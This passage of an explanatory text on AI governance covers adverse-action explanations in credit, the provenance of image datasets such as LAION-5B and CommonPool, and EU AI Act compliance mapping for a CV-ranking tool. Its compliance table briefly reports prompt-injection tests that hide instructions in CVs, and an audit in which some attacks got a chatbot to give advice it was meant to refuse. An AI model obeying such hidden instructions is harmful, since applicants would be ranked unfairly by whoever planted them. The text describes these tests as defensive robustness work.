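In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the rule about checklists to AI. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and was cutting back its own enforcement.

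After the withdrawal, the regulation still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate. But lenders no longer have an explicit statement that these requirements apply to complex algorithms, and they face less risk of enforcement by the bureau if they ignore them.

The federal government has retreated from liability for unintentional discrimination in credit, as it was already doing in hiring. The CFPB removed this liability from Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Letters explaining credit decisions cannot fill this gap, because an applicant who reads "length of residence" cannot tell whether that factor excludes one ethnic group more often than others.

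The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in credit decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's new AI framework for neglecting fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

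Colorado is going further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). In the British experiment, 92% of participants spotted the false entry using a similar list of data.

### Should lenders use only readable models?

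Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation as the model. An explanation that is right for 90% of applicants misinforms the other 10%, who cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

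Rudin also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments, she finds that the difference in accuracy is often small or absent. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) presents a readable model built for a public competition on home loan data. It was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with.

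That result comes from one data set, and a lender with thousands of inputs may get a different one. Suppose a readable model wrongly refuses 8,000 of 100,000 reliable applicants and a complex model wrongly refuses 7,000. The readable model gives clear reasons for its refusals, but it wrongly refuses 1,000 more people, most of whom would presumably prefer a loan to a clear reason for being refused.

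Readability does not ensure fairness either. Amsterdam's welfare model was readable but turned out to be biased. In *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), Gillis and Spiess argue that regulators should test the outcomes of credit models instead of inspecting their inputs. When they trained a model on different random samples from the same simulated population, the selected variables varied a great deal, although the predictions were similar overall. A regulator who read one of these models could easily attach too much importance to a variable selected by chance.

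Outcome tests have a gap too, because lenders cannot directly count the reliable applicants they refused. Good average results would not have helped CK either, since her problem was a single score that she could not check. Outcome tests and individual explanations find different faults, so a lender needs both, whichever model it uses.

The choice of model is easier to settle, because a lender can build a readable model and a complex one from the same records and compare them on later loans. If they perform about equally well, as Rudin expects, the lender has little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of post-hoc explanations. If the complex model is clearly better, the lender can justify using it as long as its explanations pass the fidelity tests. The lender should have to publish the comparison, because outsiders don't have the loan records needed to make it.

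## Data provenance: the LAION-5B image collection

Developers usually train image generators on pictures that software has collected from across the web, and they often know little about who took them or whom they show. One of the largest public collections is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. In December 2023, a study found that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

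### What a provenance record holds

A provenance record covers a dataset's source, dates, collection method, licence or other legal basis, consent, processing steps, versions and known gaps. The example below covers CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers released as a follow-up to LAION-5B. Its entries come from an audit by Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

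| Field | Entry for CommonPool |
|---|---|
| Source | Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web |
| Dates | Web snapshots from 2014 to 2022; released in April 2023 |
| Collection method | Software extracts picture links and captions, then downloads the pictures |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 for the list of links, but not for the pictures |
| Consent | None sought; people can ask for removal afterwards |
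| Processing | Filters for sexual and toxic content, face detection, removal of duplicates |
| Versions | Full set and smaller subsets; in April 2025, 21.4% of links in a sample failed |
| Known gaps | Sensitive personal data "highly likely", according to the curators |

A company could easily misread the licence entry, because CC BY 4.0 permits commercial use but here applies only to the table of links. Each picture may have its own copyright holder. The curators also intended the dataset for academic research, although the licence does not restrict it to that use.

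Developers keep this information in several forms. One is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In it, a dataset's creators answer standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, permitted uses and maintenance. CommonPool's warning about sensitive data comes from its datasheet.

A lineage log is a record that software writes at each processing step. It might show that version 2.1 of a filter ran on file A on 3 March and produced file B, reducing the number of rows from 1,000,000 to 940,000. It might also show that a team trained model C on file B. If somebody later finds a problem in file A, the developer can use the log to identify the affected models.

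A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so an auditor can check that a file is the one in the log. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture, which makes it useful for finding copies. Neither kind of hash shows whether the developer had a right to the file.

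### How LAION assembled the list

To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl for images with alt-text, a description that website owners add for screen readers and search engines. They downloaded the images and discarded those with alt-text shorter than five characters or files smaller than 5 kilobytes.

The main filter was CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture and a text match. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs.

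CLIP's score measures whether a caption fits its picture, so a leaked medical record with an accurate caption could pass the filter. LAION also used CLIP to try to remove illegal content. LAION tagged pornographic pictures but kept them in the collection, so that users could decide whether to use them. The tags covered about 3% of the collection, or some 175 million pictures.

For each pair, LAION published the link, the caption, the picture's dimensions, the CLIP score, and scores for sexual content and watermarks. The fields do not include the photographer, licence or date of collection. They also lack a hash of the picture, which CommonPool includes. Without a hash, a user cannot tell whether a link still leads to the picture that LAION filtered.

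Schuhmann and colleagues warned that LAION-5B's filters were imperfect and strongly recommended using the collection only for academic research, but companies trained commercial products on it.

### The Stanford study

Anyone could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it. Researchers had already examined LAION's collections for pornography, slurs and stereotypes. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, then searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel (2023) published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

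According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the study used hashes to identify more than 1,000 such images. Child protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images, so investigators can search for copies without looking at the pictures. The true number was probably higher, because a hash search cannot find abuse images that nobody has reported, and the study covered only part of the collection.

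404 Media reported that in a public chat in 2021, LAION's leaders had discussed the risk of collecting such images. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations.

That is about one link in 2.6 million. An auditor who inspected 10,000 random pictures would have had a 0.4% chance of finding at least one. Random samples work well for finding common problems, but an assessor has to search specifically for rare and severe ones.

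### What LAION could not undo

Deleting a link from LAION's list does not remove the picture from the web or erase the copies that developers have already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset possessed abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

Revising the collection did not change models already trained on the original. A model doesn't store its training pictures as files that a developer can delete, although researchers have made Stable Diffusion produce near-copies of some of the pictures it was trained on. The most reliable remedy is to train a new model on cleaned data, but this costs money, and any downloaded copies of the old model remain in circulation.

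The Stanford Internet Observatory asked developers to delete training sets they had built from LAION-5B or have them cleaned, according to Fortune (2023). It also wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. With a good lineage log, a developer could find out which of its models had used the affected links instead of having to assume that all of them had.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

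Hong and colleagues searched CommonPool for personal information. They downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the set, and used software to read the text in the pictures. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" found 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a working link. After removing illegible and obviously fake documents, the researchers had 805 left. They were able to match 168 of these to a public profile, usually on LinkedIn, that shared at least three details with the document, such as job title, city and graduation year.

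The sample was a thousandth of the set, so the best estimate for the whole set is 168,000 CVs and cover letters of real people. The typical chance error in a count of 168 is about its square root, or 13. Hong and colleagues allowed for roughly two and a half times that error because they were making several estimates at once, which gave a range of 136,000 to 200,000.

The true number is probably higher, because the search was in English and the count excluded real people without a public profile. Some of the documents contained the applicant's disability status, background check results, or children's birth dates. The sample also contained credit cards, passports and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition.

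CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million faces. It marked faces in only 119 of 139 pictures of people whose captions or text disclosed a full name along with race, religion or sexual orientation. Users can also turn the blurring off. A provenance record that listed "faces blurred" as a processing step would be accurate but misleading unless it also gave the detector's error rate.

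The GDPR protects the personal data in these documents even though people put them online themselves, whereas California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public. Hong and colleagues object to such exemptions because someone who posts a CV to find a job has not agreed to its use for training AI. Most of the CVs they could date were online before 2022, when hardly anyone could have foreseen that use.

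### Audits of licences and consent signals

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, has checked licences on a larger scale by tracing more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources (Longpre, Mahari et al., *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the licence information had an error rate above 50%. Sites often listed a more permissive licence than the creator had chosen, so a developer who relies on the label could unknowingly use a research-only dataset in a commercial product.

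Errors like these accumulate when developers combine datasets. If a developer merges ten datasets, each with an independent 10% chance of a wrong licence label, the chance that all ten labels are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The group's second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that supply text for AI training. A robots.txt file tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt restrictions barred crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and from 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, and they often contradicted the robots.txt files.

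Consent can change after collection. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, but the snapshots used for CommonPool predate many sites' restrictions on AI crawlers. The tool for downloading CommonPool's pictures did not check the sites' current robots.txt files, though it followed restrictions attached to individual pictures. A useful record includes which restrictions the developer checked and when.

### The cost of pirated books

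Poor provenance can be expensive, because the legal status of a copy of a book can depend on where a company got it. In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, over its use of their books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and that scanning print books the company had bought was also fair use. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

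Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but did not have to delete its models. There were far fewer works than files because many files were duplicates and the settlement covered only books that met conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office.

If the case had gone to trial, US law would have allowed damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the upper end reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 works, that is about $360 million to $72 billion. A settlement sets no precedent, and other judges may disagree with Alsup about training. Still, a company that records the source of every file can find pirated copies before it uses them, instead of during a lawsuit.

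### The EU's summary of training content

Authors can only enforce their rights if they know that a developer used their work. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. For models already on the market when the requirement took effect, providers have until August 2027.

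Providers must fill in a template from the European Commission. They give general information about the model and its data, then list the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and any others. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Providers have to give the size of the data only in broad ranges. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed precise figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the ranges as a watered-down version of that proposal.

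*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries. It splits the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider's name and contact details are present. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important ones count for more. The results give one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

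A search in January 2026 found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%. In it, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

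More providers published summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the same research group, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. Its grades include:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
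| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The low grades for usefulness reflect the omission of details that outsiders need. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers named Common Crawl as a source but did not say which version they used. Without that detail, an illustrator who took her website down in 2021 cannot tell which version to search for her pages. No provider listed the websites it had scraped, although the template asks for domains. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners could not block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

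A high grade reflects the quality of the document, not of the data. Bria AI did well partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. The graders also had no access to the training data, so they could not verify what the providers had written.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had published no summary (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

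### Why developers withhold detail

Developers' main argument against disclosing their training data is that choosing and cleaning it takes money and skill, and a rival could copy a published method. OpenAI described GPT-3's training data in detail but not GPT-4's. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes this change to growing competition.

The same concern has shaped disclosures in California, where a law has required summaries of training data since January 2026. The first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic were general and left out details that companies consider commercially sensitive, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI is challenging the law and asked a federal appeals court in November to block enforcement against the company. The court had not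 ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

The case for secrecy is stronger for some details than for others. The proportions of a data mix and the settings of its filters could help a rival considerably. The version of Common Crawl and the name of a crawler would help much less, but copyright holders need them. A list of scraped websites falls in between, because it could lead competitors to valuable sources. Regulators could examine the most sensitive details in confidence, as the EU's Court of Justice required for trade secrets in credit scoring.

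Disclosure also creates legal risk, since a developer that names its sources is easier to sue. But the EU summary is meant to help people enforce their rights. Voluntary disclosure puts open developers at a disadvantage. LAION drew years of criticism for a collection that anyone could inspect, while companies with secret collections avoided such inspection. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own work could make developers more secretive. Requiring every provider to disclose its sources reduces this disadvantage if regulators enforce the requirement.

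### What provenance cannot show

Even a complete list of sources omits much of what shapes a dataset. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure laws will not create accountability while developers' practices, standards and reasons stay hidden. LAION, for example, published its CLIP thresholds, but readers cannot tell from them which kinds of pictures the thresholds excluded most often. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the pictures that passed with those that failed.

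A fully documented dataset can also be wrong for the task. OXREC's data was publicly known to come from Sweden, but the tool's weights fitted Dutch suspects poorly. Suppose a clinic supplies 10,000 photographs of skin conditions, each with a signed consent form, a licence and a hash, and 9,500 of them show light skin. The provenance record is complete, but a model trained on the photographs may miss cancers on dark skin. If the record includes skin tone, an assessor can see the imbalance and knows what to test. The assessor still needs a bias check to measure how many cancers the model misses in each group. The AI Act's data governance article requires high-risk systems to have representative data as well as documented origins.

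## Compliance mapping: the EU AI Act and a CV-ranking tool

The EU AI Act sets many duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to use representative data. A compliance map links each duty to the company's evidence and names an owner for it.

Suppose a vendor in Ghent with 40 employees plans to sell software that ranks CVs. The software compares each CV with the job description and gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. The vendor built it on another company's language model, which the vendor trained further on 60,000 past applications, each labelled by whether the applicant got an interview. Sales will start in January 2028. The first customer is a clothing chain with its head office in Belgium and branches in New York, Chicago, Hartford and Denver.

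### Purpose, roles and classification

The vendor first describes the tool and how people will use it. "Helps recruiters find talent" is too vague to test. "Ranks CVs in Dutch, French or English for shop and office jobs" is better, because testers know which CVs to collect and customers know not to use the tool for CVs in German. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) recommends precise, testable statements of purpose. The vendor also needs such a statement later, to judge whether an updated system is still the one it assessed.

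The description should also cover how recruiters use the ranking in practice. If 400 people apply and recruiters open only the top 20 CVs, the ranking in effect rejects the other 380 applicants.

Next, the vendor identifies itself as the provider and the clothing chain as the deployer. The company that supplies the language model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the vendor.

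If the chain's recruiters paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask it to rank them, the chain's role may change to that of provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer would normally have to hand over documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. In that case, the chain would have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

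The third step is to classify the use. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has one of the uses the Act lists. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a listed use. A provider can declare that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only converts CVs into a standard format. The provider must still document this judgement and register the system, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. The Ghent vendor can't use this exception because its tool scores applicants on their personal data, which is profiling, and the exception does not cover profiling.

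### Which duties apply, and from when

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

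According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market before the duties start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. By launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the vendor could postpone most of the work, perhaps for years, but an authority might later decide that retraining the model was a significant change. Systems for public authorities, such as OXREC, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

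Most providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and products that already need outside certification. The vendor can therefore declare its own tool compliant. An authority can still check the tool later and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a small company, the maximum is the lower of the two. Small companies may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

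### The map

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The vendor's map might look like this, with invented test results:

| Article | Control | Test | Document | Owner | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Quarterly review of risks | Workshop with recruiters and job seekers | Risk register | Product manager | Workshop held, but without job seekers |
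| 10: data governance | Review of data for gaps and bias | Selection and error rates by group | Datasheet, bias report | Data lead | Sex and age only; nothing on ethnicity |
| 11: technical documentation | Update with every release | Outside engineer repeats a test using only the file | Technical file | Compliance officer | Engineer succeeded |
| 12: record-keeping | Automatic log of CV, score and software version | Reproduce 50 old scores | Log, retention policy | Lead engineer | 50 of 50 reproduced |
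| 13: information for deployers | Instructions for use | Recruiters answer questions about the tool's limits | Instructions, test report | Product manager | None |
| 14: human oversight | Recruiters can open every CV and change the order | Place 20 strong CVs low in the ranking | Test report | Training manager | Recruiters found 6 of 20 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Limits on errors, filter for hidden text | Reformat 500 CVs; hide instructions in 100 | Test report | Lead engineer | 455 of 500 scores stable; 9 of 100 attacks worked |

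The row for Article 13 has no evidence, so the vendor knows what to do next. The row for Article 14 is harder to interpret because it has a control, a test and a report, even though the recruiters missed 14 of the 20 strong applicants. As with the Dutch probation service's privacy assessment, the document alone proves little, so a useful map records each test's result and the limit the vendor set for it.

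The vendor must also decide which problems should stop a release. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) suggests separating hard constraints from soft ones. Someone must fix a breach of a hard constraint before the process continues, while staff record a breach of a soft one and take it into account later. A hidden sentence that moves an applicant to the top of the list could breach a hard constraint, and a small, unexplained difference between age groups could breach a soft one.

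The vendor also needs a quality management system, a plan for monitoring the tool after sale and an entry in the EU's database of high-risk systems. The clothing chain needs its own map because, as a deployer, it has to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep logs and inform applicants.

### Sensitive data and bias tests

The vendor has no evidence on ethnicity because it has never asked applicants for theirs. The GDPR generally forbids organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An organisation that protects privacy by not collecting this data cannot easily tell whether it treats the groups differently.

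The amended Act addresses this conflict in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- the provider limits re-use of the data and protects it, for example with pseudonyms
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access
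- no other party receives or sees the data
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- the provider records why it needed the data.

The vendor should begin with tests that need no sensitive data about real people, because of the first condition. It can copy CVs, replace a typically Flemish name with a typically Moroccan one and compare the scores. Forster and colleagues propose a similar test that swaps gendered expressions in interview transcripts.

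A name swap shows whether the software reacts to names, but it can miss proxies for ethnicity. If the software marks down foreign degrees, both copies of a CV lose the same number of points and the test shows no difference. To measure how the tool treats each ethnic group overall, the vendor would need to know real applicants' ethnicity. It would record this reason under the sixth condition.

Under the fourth condition, an outside auditor probably counts as another party and would then have to work with totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. Under the fifth, once the vendor has deleted the data, it cannot repeat the test on its next version without asking new applicants for the same information. Applicants who agree to give it may also differ from those who refuse.

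The amendment extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but it does not oblige them to test for bias. The clothing chain could therefore check its own results. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, reported in the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to define the scope clearly and, according to an article on Mondaq, to limit it to cases where the risk from bias is serious enough. The final text refers to bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. Most bias in hiring would meet that description, so the main safeguard is the strict necessity requirement.

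### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a figure. In the vendor's test, 455 of 500 CVs, or 91%, kept nearly the same score when testers changed the layout. The vendor has to choose the limit that determines whether 91% is enough.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a rule for choosing it:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

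The claimed level is the performance the provider states in its technical documentation. The floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose the provider claims 95%, tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and uses a floor of 90%. The threshold is 92%, so the tool fails. If the provider had claimed only 92%, the threshold would have been 90% and the same tool would have passed.

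A provider can thus make the test easier by promising less. Paul and Nandy's safeguard is to record all three numbers with their sources so that an assessor can challenge them. This works only if someone outside the company reads the record, but for most high-risk systems no outsider has to read it before the system is sold.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request. If the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal and a provider follows it, the provider's system gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Providers may use other methods, but must then show that these satisfy the law.

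The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to reach the Official Journal. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that an earlier draft did not get enough votes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

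EN 18286 helps the CV tool's vendor meet the duty to have a quality management system, but it doesn't fill any of the rows for Articles 9 to 15 in the compliance map. A vendor can follow an orderly procedure for approving bias tests and still approve a biased tool.

The standards for those rows are still drafts. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists prEN 18228, on risk management, which was open for comment in Germany until 11 November 2026. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for comment in October. The vendor can use the drafts as guidance but gets no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the final versions.

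Private organisations write these standards, although the standards strongly influence what the law means in practice. A non-governmental organisation complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (25 November 2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the content of each standard before approving it. But she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to work more openly.

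### Who decides what "fair" means?

The draft bias standard lets the provider choose a fairness measure. As Napolitano (2026) describes in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, then chooses and justifies a measure for each risk. It must set its tolerance for errors before testing and record the results in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft requires tests of the data and the tool's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes.

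Napolitano illustrates the choice with applicants who wear blue or red shoes. In each group 100 people apply, and 50 of the blue group and 20 of the red group are qualified. Suppose a tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and wrongly recommends 10% of the others:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the group recommended | 45% | 24% |
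| Share of recommended people who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

By New York's measure, this tool's impact ratio would be 24 ÷ 45, or 0.53, far below four-fifths, even though a vendor that chose equal error rates as its measure could call the tool fair. An employer might also complain that a recommendation is less reliable for red-shoe applicants. As with Amsterdam's welfare model, the tool can't treat the groups equally on every measure at once because their base rates differ.

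Napolitano mainly worries that applicants will not see which measure the provider chose, because only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. The provider also usually assesses its own tool. The draft's scope gives this worry some support. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification of the system, so a company could specify its aims so narrowly that an inconvenient gap does not count as unwanted.

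Flexibility also makes sense because a CV tool, a sepsis alert and a face search harm people in different ways, so one compulsory measure would suit some of them badly. Even within hiring, a fixed measure can be poor, as New York's impact ratio shows. Setting the tolerance in advance at least stops a provider from running ten tests and reporting only the one it passed, although the provider can still set a generous tolerance.

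Flexibility would be easier to defend if the choices were public. A standard could let the provider choose its main measure but require it to publish the four figures in the table for every group. Some of this information may become public anyway, because the EU database will contain the instructions for use of most high-risk systems, and these must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. How much is published will depend largely on how often providers decide that this is appropriate.

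### Adding New York, Illinois, Connecticut and Colorado

The clothing chain's American branches are also subject to other laws. A table that compares the requirements of several laws or standards is often called a crosswalk. The details for Illinois and Connecticut come from the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

| | EU | New York City | Illinois | Connecticut | Colorado |
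|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 December 2027 | In force; enforced since July 2023 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Selection rates by group | Part of the evidence on bias | Annual audit by an independent auditor | Evidence of discriminatory effects | Courts may consider it | To be confirmed |
| Postcode swap in copied CVs | Part of the evidence on bias | Not required | Evidence on use of zip codes as proxies | Courts may consider it | To be confirmed |
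| Notice to applicants or staff | Required | Required in advance | Required; details undecided | Required, with the tool's name and data sources | Provisional: required |
| Right to see and correct data | Under the GDPR | Not in this law | Not in this law | Not in this law | Provisional: required |

The Colorado column is provisional until the chain's lawyers confirm how far the duties that the state's amended AI law places on banks also apply to employers. The original 2024 law covered both employment and lending.

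Selection rates by group are useful under at least four of the laws. The vendor can calculate them itself for the EU, but New York requires an independent auditor, so paying that auditor to test the Belgian data too could save work. Each test still needs data from the relevant applicants, because results for applicants in Belgium are weak evidence about applicants in Chicago, whose CVs list different schools, names and employers.

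Illinois prohibits AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, whatever the employer intended. It also bans using zip codes as proxies for protected groups. Checking the tool's list of inputs would not be enough, because a language model receives the address at the top of the CV along with the rest of the text. The vendor can remove addresses before they reach the model, then test the removal by swapping zip codes in copies of the CVs.

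To fulfil the notice duties, someone has to write the notice, send it on time and keep proof, which no test of the software can do. In Illinois, the chain does not yet know exactly what to write, because the state postponed its detailed rules in June 2026. Connecticut requires the notice to include the tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds and sources of data, and contact details. It does not require a bias audit, but its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case. This gives an employer there a reason to test, as long as it also acts on bad results, which could otherwise help the applicant's case.

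### Attempts to automate the map

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks for language models based on the AI Act's principles. The first 12 models they tested had shortcomings, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. The vendor could use such benchmarks to compare suppliers of language models, but the benchmarks would not cover its 60,000 applications or how recruiters use the ranking.

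Paul and Nandy automate the checks on a complete system. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and related duties into 43 criteria that software tests before each release and during use. They compared the results with reviews by legal and engineering experts for two systems:

| | Advisory chatbot | Marketing text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found by experts | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, found with the software | 8 | 4 |
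| Hours of expert audit | 72 | Not reported |
| Hours with the software | 18 | Not reported |

People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the software had flagged. The problems were practical. For instance, staff checked only 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and 8% of 200 attacks produced advice that the chatbot was supposed to refuse.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The comparison covers only two systems and would not reveal a problem that both the experts and the software missed. Paul and Nandy also acknowledge that the criteria reflect their own reading of the Act. Their software leaves out classification, quality management and registration. In the CV example, it could have reproduced the 50 old scores automatically, but a person would still have had to decide whether the chain had become a provider.

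*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, starts from risks instead of legal articles. It divides AI risks into 70 subcategories and maps them to 18 frameworks, so that an auditor can reuse one test for several frameworks.

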